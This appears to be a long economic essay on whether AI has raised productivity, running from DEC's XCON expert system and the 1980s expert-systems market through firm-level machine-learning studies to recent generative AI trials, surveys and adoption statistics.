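DEC's customers chose the components of their VAX computers from a wide range. Some orders included incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones, so technical editors had to check each order and write assembly instructions, which held up production. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate this job had failed.

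John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, originally called R1, to do it. The program stored a description of the order and compared it with rules, each of which paired a set of conditions with an action. For example, a rule might add a controller if the order included a disk drive but nothing to run it. That change could cause other rules to apply, and the program continued until the order was complete. It then produced diagrams showing how to arrange the components, which typically numbered about 90. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of university teaching notes.

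Sources give two figures for XCON's savings, but none names who calculated them. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year, and the teaching notes say XCON "was reckoned" to save the same amount. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, an unsigned web article, calls its $40 million figure an estimate. Both figures probably came from DEC, because outsiders would not have had the records needed to calculate them. It is unclear whether either figure deducts the cost of running XCON.

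The savings are at least plausible. If XCON handled about 13,000 orders a year, $25 million to $40 million comes to roughly $1,900 to $3,100 an order. Avoiding a few mistakes and delays might have saved that much, since a VAX could cost more than $100,000. The total was 0.3 to 0.5 percent of DEC's sales, which were about $7.6 billion in its 1986 financial year.

DEC had to invest in maintenance and training as well as the program itself. XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon and 2,500 a few years later, because DEC kept adding products and finding gaps in the program. The engineers who took over had no experience with expert systems and needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for people who would support such systems. Polit thought maintenance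 was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Supporters of the delay view emphasise this kind of complementary investment, and at DEC it seems to have paid off within a few years. XCON also saved labour and materials, so there is no sign that DEC gained only at its competitors' expense.

### How many XCONs would have moved GDP

US GDP was about $4.6 trillion in 1986, so raising it by 0.1 percent would have taken $4.6 billion, or 115 savings of $40 million each or 184 of $25 million. Those savings would have raised the level of output only once. Adding 0.1 percentage points to growth every year would have required at least as many new savings each year.

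In principle, there were enough expert systems for their savings to matter in national statistics. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter edited by the analyst Paul Harmon, counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. If 300 of them had each saved as much as XCON, the total would have been $7.5 billion to $12 billion a year.

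But XCON was famous because it was exceptional. According to Time, it was for several years the only commercial expert system that companies could use to judge what the technology was worth. If 300 large systems saved an average of $2 million each per year and 5,000 small ones saved an average of $50,000 each, together they would have saved $850 million a year, or about 0.015 percent of US output in 1989. Those averages are guesses, but they show how a technology can have thousands of satisfied users and still have too small an effect to see in national figures.

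Better evidence on the average is hard to find. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or seconds. However, companies are more likely to publicise successes, and speeding up a task does not necessarily make a firm more productive. *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (Sviokla, 1989) observed that little of the research on such systems measured their effect on the organisations using them.

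Adoption was uneven too. Time reported that IBM had 50 expert systems running and that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. In Britain, though, Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for expert systems in actual use and found few. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, also found that they were used very little, and often in routine roles. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the British projects already operating as relatively simple, although they thought this could help correct executives' misconceptions about the technology.

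### Why companies dropped their systems

The most informative study of what happened next is *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), by the information-systems researcher T. Grandon Gill. He traced by telephone a subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third of these were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

Gill found that the short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic goals. They ended mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept them, their developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or priorities changed.

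This supports part of the delay view, because it shows that good software was not enough without changes in the organisation around it. But the timing fits the rest of that view less well. Brynjolfsson and Hitt later found that the gains from computers peaked after about seven years, so expert systems built between 1982 and 1986 should have been most valuable between 1989 and 1993. By then, companies had stopped using most of the systems in Gill's study.

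Managerial failure is also hard to separate from economic failure. If a system needs two scarce specialists to keep it useful, losing them is a staffing problem that becomes an economic one when the company has to pay to replace them. A manager who lets a system lapse has probably decided that it isn't worth the trouble, even if it met its original target. The people Gill reached may also have preferred to blame management rather than the design. Without a comparison group of ordinary business programs, it is hard to know whether a survival rate of one-third was unusually low.

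Even so, the study is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the second AI winter, that companies discovered expert systems were useless. Many of the systems did what their builders intended. DEC kept XCON running because the company trained people to maintain it, and checking orders was important enough to justify that expense.

### Sales forecasts and the Lisp machine makers

Investors expected much more than the market delivered. Gill cites a forecast of a $4 billion market that proved too high by an order of magnitude, which implies sales of around $400 million. Harmon's newsletter put the 1989 income of American companies selling tools for building expert systems at $104.7 million, including consulting. That figure excludes hardware and most of what customers spent on their own staff. The research firm Ovum's estimates were about twice as high, but still far below $4 billion.

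The newsletter also allows a more precise test, because it had forecast sales of each type of tool a year earlier.

| Type of tool | Forecast for 1989 | Estimated sales | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | 41% |
| Written in Lisp | 1,100 | 970 | 12% |
| For one specific kind of problem | 200 | More than 200 | None |

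Sales of small PC tools also fell short of the 70,000 forecast. Four of the five forecasts were too high, which suggests hype. But the market was still growing, and the vendors' total income had risen 19 percent in a year. Cutter Information Corp. told its readers that "the AI winter is over" and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990.

Harmon took a different view at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). He said that, decades on, the idea that every company would run several expert systems had not worked out, and that the business model had been wrong from the beginning. Brad Allen of the software company Inference explained how vendors had misread demand. The federal government and other early customers bought eagerly, and Inference was soon taking in a million dollars a month, but they were experimenting. Afterward,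 many decided that the tools were too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

The makers of Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI research, suffered most. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, say the machines appealed to programmers because their large displays and flexible software made it easier to work out what a program should do while writing it. But businesses preferred to run finished systems in daily use on mainframes, where many employees could use them at once, or on PCs.

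By 1990 Lisp workstations still made up about 20 percent of the hardware used for expert systems, but Cutter Information Corp. believed customers had bought most of them before 1989. Symbolics, one of the two main makers, was moving into software, and the other, Texas Instruments, was keeping a low profile. IBM, DEC and Sun, which sold ordinary computers, expected expert systems to increase their sales, and Sun said AI already brought in about 5 percent of its revenue. Many customers had moved to more convenient computers, so the failure of the Lisp machine makers is poor evidence of whether users benefited.

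Cheap PC software is a small test of whether AI pays off quickly once people can run it on machines they already own. VP-Expert, which cost $249 or less, had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989. Many of the buyers were schools, and most users of such tools were programmers or students learning about the technology or building small applications. According to the newsletter, the tools were still too difficult for anyone else. A low price and a familiar machine clearly weren't enough for a quick payoff in 1989, though the comparison with chatbots is limited because they are far easier to use.

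The vendors' small income also limits what the productivity J-curve can explain. Even if customers had invested nine dollars in training and new procedures for every dollar they paid the vendors, the total would have been only about $1 billion in 1989, or 0.02 percent of US output. Uncounted investment on that scale could not have hidden a large rise in productivity.

### The AI effect

These totals may understate how useful AI was because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a method AI once it works reliably and becomes part of ordinary software. A successful project may end up as a database feature and drop out of the totals, while failed projects are still counted as AI.

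Several expert-system companies moved into other kinds of software. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, Inference moved into software for managing customer relationships, and IntelliCorp, which sold the leading Lisp tool, turned to object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software. In 1990 Harmon's newsletter predicted that the term "expert systems" would disappear within the year and be replaced by "knowledge-based systems".

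Machine translation is an even clearer example. ALPAC defined it as going from source text to useful English without any human translation or editing, which excluded most of the ways computers were already helping translators. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they did not know, and a computer printed a glossary of them. In a small experiment, translators who had the glossary took about 40 percent less time on average and made a third fewer errors. ALPAC's report condemned machine translation but recommended aids of this kind.

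People disagree about how much of AI's contribution disappeared from view this way. At the 2018 meeting, the software-industry veteran Burton Grad argued that airlines, railways and many other businesses now use knowledge-based systems, although the companies that pioneered them did not get the money. Harmon replied that companies were not building expert systems under another name, and that in many cases they needed something simpler. The disagreement may have been partly about definitions, since a few dozen rules in a loan-approval program could count as a descendant of XCON or as ordinary programming.

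The AI effect could change how much productivity growth is credited to AI, but not the total. Productivity grew slowly in the 1980s, so AI under other names did not produce a boom then. Such AI may have contributed to the faster growth after 1995, when businesses were using much more software, but nobody has separated its contribution from that of other programs.

### Diagnosis as a small part of the job

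Senator pointed out that expert systems helped with only a small part of a professional's job, such as diagnosis. This fits the pattern of systems that cut hours from a task but had little visible effect on the firm. It may also help explain why Gill found that users were reluctant and managers lost interest. A doctor who spends a tenth of the day on diagnosis, for example, has little reason to learn a new program and type in every symptom.

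Senator's explanation works less well for the two best-documented cases. Translating was most of a translator's job, and machine translation failed because the results were poor. Checking orders was likewise the main task that XCON took over from DEC's technical editors, which is probably one reason it succeeded. But order checking was a small part of DEC's costs, and translation was a tiny part of the American economy. The explanation is therefore more convincing for the weak national effect than for the failure of particular systems.

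By Senator's figures, investment in AI in 2024 was more than 80 times investment in expert systems in 1985, after adjusting for inflation. Expert systems were too small to affect national statistics, but small size will be a much less convincing explanation if current spending has no visible effect. Generative AI can also help with many tasks without anyone writing rules for each one, so it could affect a much larger share of a professional's day.

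## Did machine learning raise productivity in the 2010s?

Machine learning worked far better than the expert systems of the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best programs mislabelled more than 30 percent of photographs in a standard test in 2010 but less than 5 percent in 2016, about the human error rate. By 2017 Facebook was using neural networks for over 4.5 billion translations a day, half a century after ALPAC judged machine translation a failure. But US productivity grew slowly throughout the decade, and it is unclear whether even the firms that adopted machine learning became more productive.

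### Watson and the driverless car

Two of the decade's best-known forecasts were about cancer treatment and driverless cars. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, became famous in 2011 when it beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its campaign to end cancer, beginning with leukaemia. That month IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told colleagues she hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years.

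MD Anderson spent about $62 million on the project, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before the system got beyond testing. The hospital had meanwhile switched to a new electronic records system that Watson did not work with. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by a related product, Watson for Oncology. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, before Rometty's ten years were up. In 2026 IBM uses the name mainly for watsonx, a set of AI tools for businesses.

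Ford said in 2016 that it would have a mass-produced car without a steering wheel in taxi service by 2021, but it closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla didn't start a robotaxi service until 2025, and it was small. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. As of 2026 it carries paying passengers in several American cities, but almost all cars on the road still need a human driver.

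Driverless cars are a better example than Watson of gains that come late, because the technology eventually worked and the forecasts were wrong mainly about timing and scale. Neither could have raised productivity much in the 2010s. Firms that used machine learning then mostly applied it to more ordinary tasks, such as checking products for defects or forecasting sales.

### Few firms, but many large ones

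*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 70 percent of executives at companies investing in AI expected it to transform their companies and industries within five years. But few companies were investing in AI.

The US Census Bureau sent its 2018 Annual Business Survey to 850,000 firms and asked about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that 5.8 percent of firms had used at least one of them in production in 2017. Those firms employed 18.2 percent of workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation* (Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki, 2022) found that 5.8 percent of firms in Germany were using AI in 2019.

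The two American figures differ so much because most firms are tiny and large firms adopted first. American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but account for 56.2 percent of employment, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by TechInformed. Suppose a town has one firm with 1,000 employees and 99 firms with ten each. If the large firm and four small ones use AI, the adoption rate is 5 percent by firm but 52 percent by employment (1,040 of 1,990 workers).

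The weighted figure is more useful for judging AI's possible effect on the economy, but like any adoption rate, it doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI. Only 2.2 percent of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production. The gap between the two measures has persisted. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists adoption rates of 18 percent by firm in December 2025 and 78 percent weighted by employment in November 2025, although these come from different surveys with different questions.

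AI adoption in manufacturing seems to have risen slowly. About 12 percent of manufacturing firms used AI in 2017. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, estimate that 12.6 percent of manufacturing plants used it in 2021 by a similar definition, or 22.8 percent by a broader one. Even by the broader definition, plants relied on AI for only about 8 percent of production. Forty-three percent of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 28 percent said they had no use for it.

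### Why adopters look more productive

Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is misleading, because well-run firms are more likely to adopt new technology and would be more productive anyway. Suppose well-run firms produce 10 percent more than others from the same inputs, and AI adds nothing. If 60 percent of adopters are well run but only 20 percent of other firms are, adopters will still appear about 4 percent more productive.

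Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing adopters with similar firms that don't use AI, or by comparing each adopter's productivity before and after adoption. They can also look for an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to use AI but does not affect its productivity in any other way.

*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) covers 5,851 German firms, of which 409 used AI in 2018. The AI users had almost three times as many employees on average, and half of them did research continuously, compared with 19 percent of the others. With the same labour, capital and materials, AI users sold 13.9 percent more. Adjusting for age, industry, research, new equipment and spending on software reduced the difference to 5.5–5.7 percent. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from other differences between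 the firms, and some of the remainder may have too.

Their instrumental variables were the number of AI users in a firm's industry, the firm's past spending on innovation, and whether internal resistance had held up its innovation projects. These gave a larger estimate of AI's benefit, but they are open to doubt because past innovation spending can raise productivity without AI, and a workforce that resists new ideas may be hard to manage in other ways. The researchers' controls for research and recent equipment help, but the smaller estimate seems safer.

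### Growth through new products

AI seems to have helped German firms more with new products than with cutting costs. Rammer and colleagues link it to about 18 percent of German firms' sales of products that were new to the world and about 6 percent of the business sector's annual cost savings.

Babina and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. They followed 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018 and measured investment in AI by the share of employees whose CVs showed AI skills. In companies where this share rose by one standard deviation more (a measure of the typical difference between companies), sales grew by an extra 19.5 percent and employment by 18.1 percent. These companies also obtained more trademarks and product patents. But their workforces grew about as fast as their sales, so sales per worker hardly changed. TFP hardly changed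 either.

The estimated gain in productivity, measured as sales per worker, was 1.3 percent over eight years. The standard error was 2.2 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3 percent loss to a gain of almost 6 percent. Sales per worker would understate the benefit if customers got better products without paying more for them.

To deal with selection, Babina and colleagues used companies' existing ties to universities as an instrument. Before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI specialists, some companies already hired from universities that were strong in AI research. These companies later found AI specialists easier to recruit, and they had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. With this instrument, AI again predicted faster growth in sales and employment, but not higher productivity.

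In the same study, industries that invested more in AI grew faster overall, in both sales and employment, which suggests that adopters did not grow merely by taking business from rivals. The largest companies benefited most, however, and this comparison would miss sales taken from companies in other industries.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about productivity in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*. They studied 2,600 listed American companies with patents between 2011 and 2021, and estimated that AI raised TFP by 8.87 percent among adopters and lowered it by 0.7 percent among other companies, for a net aggregate gain of 0.61 percent. The loss among non-adopters suggests that some of the adopters' gain, though not most of it, came from rivals. Companies that patent inventions are probably better placed than most to use AI, which may be one reason the estimate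 is so much higher than Babina and colleagues'.

### The dip in American factories

Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues (2025) compared about 28,500 plants in 2021 and found that plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity, after allowing for differences in management, equipment and other digital technology. They also measured how about 55,000 manufacturing firms changed between 2012 and 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. An increase in AI use of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of almost 2 percent in the value that firms added with given inputs.

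A third method, using an instrumental variable, gave a loss of 44 percent, which needs some explanation. Plants whose managers did not report a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. Their labour productivity was also about 6 percent lower. The method assumes that the extra AI caused the whole difference and scales it up to a full standard deviation of AI use. In logarithms:

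−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

This corresponds to a 54 percent fall in labour productivity. The equivalent calculation for TFP gives the 44 percent.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies the productivity difference by twelve, along with any bias in it. For example, managers who complain about a lack of AI expertise may run more ambitious plants, which would be more productive anyway. McElheran and colleagues checked two kinds of plant where expertise had no clear effect on AI use, and found no significant difference in productivity there either. That is reassuring, but they do not regard the 44 percent estimate as typical, because it applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. The other two estimates are a better guide to the average loss.

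Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster afterwards. By 2021, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment and 0.3 percent more in labour productivity. The productivity J-curve predicts such a rise after an early dip, but this one is much smaller than the earlier loss of nearly 2 percent. The estimates also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so the true average was probably lower.

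The results varied greatly with a firm's age. The figures below are calculated from the study's estimates and show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI.

| Age of firm | Change in TFP, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

Only the 25-year-old firm dips and then recovers, and it recovers only slightly. Young firms gain from the start, while the oldest lose and do not recover within the period. The estimates assume that the effect changes smoothly with age, and the age pattern in the last column is only weakly significant. Still, they suggest that the average J-curve combines very different outcomes, and that some old firms may never have reached the rising part.

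McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to both real disruption and uncounted investment. Using their instrument, they found that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. Older plants also gave up some management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. This could account for about half of their productivity loss. Young firms may have done better because they had fewer established routines to disrupt.

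### Industrial robots as a comparison

The evidence for industrial robots is more favourable. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied robot use by industry in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Industries that installed more robots relative to hours worked had larger gains.

Evidence on robots applies only loosely to machine learning. Czarnitzki and colleagues note that many robots use no AI and that robots make up only a small part of firms' use of AI. Graetz and Michaels's data also end before the machine-learning wave began. A robot that welds car doors does a job the factory already understands, and its output is easy to count, whereas a program that forecasts sales is useful only if managers change what they order or produce in response.

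Acemoglu and others studied both robots and AI in US Census data. According to Babina and colleagues, they found that firms using robots or specialised software had higher labour productivity, but found no such relationship for AI. Selection could explain the result for robots, since productive firms are more likely to buy them. It is harder to see why selection would hide a large benefit from AI, unless struggling firms were especially likely to adopt it.

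### Low adoption and the national figures

Low adoption alone could explain why national statistics did not move. Suppose every American firm using AI in 2017 had gained as much as the German study suggests. German AI users spent about 29 percent of their sales revenue on materials and other purchases, so 5.6 percent more sales from the same inputs means about 8 percent more value added. If American adopters' share of output was similar to their 18 percent share of employment, then:

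0.18 × 8% ≈ 1.4%

That is about 0.3 percentage points a year over the five years from 2012. Growth had fallen by 1.5 points after the mid-2000s, and a gain this small would have been hard to distinguish from other influences on it. To add a full point a year, adopters would have had to become about 28 percent more productive, far more than even Acharya and colleagues estimate.

But low adoption was probably not the only reason. American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity on average, and Babina and colleagues found no clear productivity gain among large listed companies. If more firms had adopted AI in the same way, the national productivity figures might have been no better, and the manufacturing figures could have been worse.

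The firm data slightly favour the view that gains come late over the view that they are small. The disruption in older factories is consistent with firms having to reorganise before they benefit. A Finnish study summarised by Czarnitzki and colleagues also found that productivity took at least three years to rise after adoption, and rose only at large firms. But Babina and colleagues found that companies investing in AI between 2010 and 2014 were still no more productive by 2018, and the recovery in American manufacturing was modest. Both results are also consistent with small gains.

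The idea that rivalry between firms cancelled the gains has less support, because whole industries that invested in AI grew. Products may still have improved in ways that went unmeasured, since AI seems to have helped most with new products. These studies cannot test whether generative AI will raise productivity faster, but they suggest that older firms may find even a capable technology disruptive.

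The manufacturing data, which end in 2022, may also stop too early to show the largest gains. If the seven-year lag for computers applies to AI, firms that adopted it in 2017 would have seen their largest gains in 2024. Following the same firms for longer would be a better test, although some of them would also have been using generative AI by 2024, making the effects of the older technology harder to isolate.

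## Do generative AI's gains on tasks reach the firm?

Generative AI can make individual tasks much faster, yet most executives say it has not changed their firm's productivity. Both can be true, because people use AI for a small part of their work and turn only some of the time they save into extra output.

### The first trials

In an early randomised trial published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang paid 453 professionals to do two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and graders rated their work 18 percent higher, with the weakest writers gaining most.

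Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied almost 5,200 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs at a software company. The company was gradually giving agents an AI assistant that suggested replies for them to send to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced barely improved. The company did not hand out the assistant at random, but the gradual introduction let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

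Answering customers is most of a support agent's job, so a gain on that task was also a gain for the worker. Most office jobs are more varied. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues studied Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings, among more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive it. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, which is 5 percent of a 40-hour week. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of other work these users did. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) points out that people mainly used Copilot for tasks that needed no coordination with colleagues.

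### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR's first trial with programmers, in early 2025, found that AI slowed them down. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved about 20 percent.

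METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

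METR considers the newer estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. The average saving across all ten would be 24 percent, but if she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure only 10 percent.

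AI agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they find it valuable, but doesn't prove that they work faster, since developers in the first trial felt faster while working more slowly.

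### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the gains in workers' pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to payroll records.

When the researchers compared how chatbot users' and non-users' earnings and hours had changed since November 2022, they found no effect from chatbots, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. They also found none among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours of work either. Users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more, but these gaps existed before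 ChatGPT.

Work changed in other ways. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 percent of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training, 93 percent had used one and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Some users also moved into new occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few switched to affect average earnings.

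The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not affected pay or staffing by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. Payroll data would not show that a clerk was handling 5 percent more cases for the same salary. The effect on output was probably still modest, since an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average.

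### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives about AI's effects on their own firms over the previous three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, and central banks helped recruit most of them.

| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity | Expected gain over the next three years |
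|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

In the March revision of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of these firms used AI and 89 percent saw no effect on productivity. The effects are executives' own estimates, and nobody measured AI's effect on each firm. Press accounts usually say that about 70 percent used AI and over 80 percent saw no measurable effect on productivity, which is roughly right except for the word "measurable". Their figures come from the paper's February 2026 abstract, where the second figure covers employment as well as productivity.

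The 89 percent also includes firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about 16 percent of users (11 out of 69) reported one. Countries with more users did not consistently have more firms reporting an effect. Australia had the fewest users but the most firms reporting an effect.

To calculate an average, the researchers counted effects below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and larger ones as 7.5 percent. The average gain in sales per employee from AI was 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percent a year. This is probably an underestimate, because an executive whose firm had gained 1 percent might easily have answered "no impact". If half the firms that gave that answer had really gained 1 percent, the average would be about 0.7 percent over the three years.

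The executives expected a gain over the next three years almost five times as large as the one they reported. Their good record of forecasting their own sales and employment a year ahead is a reason to take this forecast seriously. But a firm can check its sales forecast against its accounts, and it has no similar way to learn what its productivity would have been without AI.

### A quarter of American businesses

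The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks, and it has changed the wording of the question twice. The businesses report much lower use than the executives did. The figures below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Date | What the question covered | Businesses using AI |
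|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | Any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The jump in November 2025 came from the broader question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the later name change followed an executive order. The new name seems to have made little difference so far. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, adoption averaged 40.7 percent over the six surveys to early October.

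AI adoption has grown slightly faster than businesses predicted. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. By October, the share using it was higher than that.

Other measures give higher numbers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Its data come from customers of Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software, who are probably keener on new technology than most firms. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, including image generation and robotics, which may have reminded them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. TechInformed reports that the Federal Reserve treats the survey's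 78 percent for the United States as a share of the workforce, not of firms. The Census figure is the best guide to how many ordinary businesses knowingly use AI, although only about 10 percent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacts respond.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees used generative AI at 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms counted themselves as users, so some staff had evidently started using it on their own. Employees mostly used it for writing, searching for information and analysing documents.

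For *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which of those they had used AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had at least half of workers using AI for them. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also used AI lightly, for about 1.5 hours a week.

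### Do 95 percent of pilots fail?

The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a mid-2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They reported how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

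| Stage | AI built for a specific business task | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated it | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented it successfully | 5% | 40% |

The famous 95 percent figure is the share of all organisations in the first column without a successful pilot, including the 80 percent that never ran one. Of the 20 percent that did, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20), so the failure rate was 75 percent. For general-purpose chatbots, it was 20 percent.

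Even these rates are rough. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, and the researchers did not check company accounts. A pilot that was still running, or that saved a little time, could count as a failure. The interviewees were not a representative sample of businesses. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report recommended as part of the solution.

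A failure rate of 75 percent would not be very surprising for new business software, since only about a third of the expert systems that Gill traced were still thriving after five years. The NANDA figures are reasonable evidence that companies found it hard to put custom AI tools into regular use in 2025, but they can't be used to estimate what firms earned from AI.

### How 30 percent becomes 1.5 percent

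A large time saving on some tasks can produce only a small gain for the firm, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose AI saves 30 percent of the time on tasks that fill 20 percent of working hours, half the staff use it, and they turn half of the time they save into extra output. The firm's output would then rise by about 1.5 percent.

| Level | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | | 30% |
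| A worker who uses AI | 30% × 20% | 6% |
| The whole staff | 6% × 50% | 3% |
| The firm's output | 3% × 50% | 1.5% |

In a firm of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, the 50 users save 2.4 hours each, or 120 hours in total. The firm gets extra output from 60 of those hours, out of 4,000 worked.

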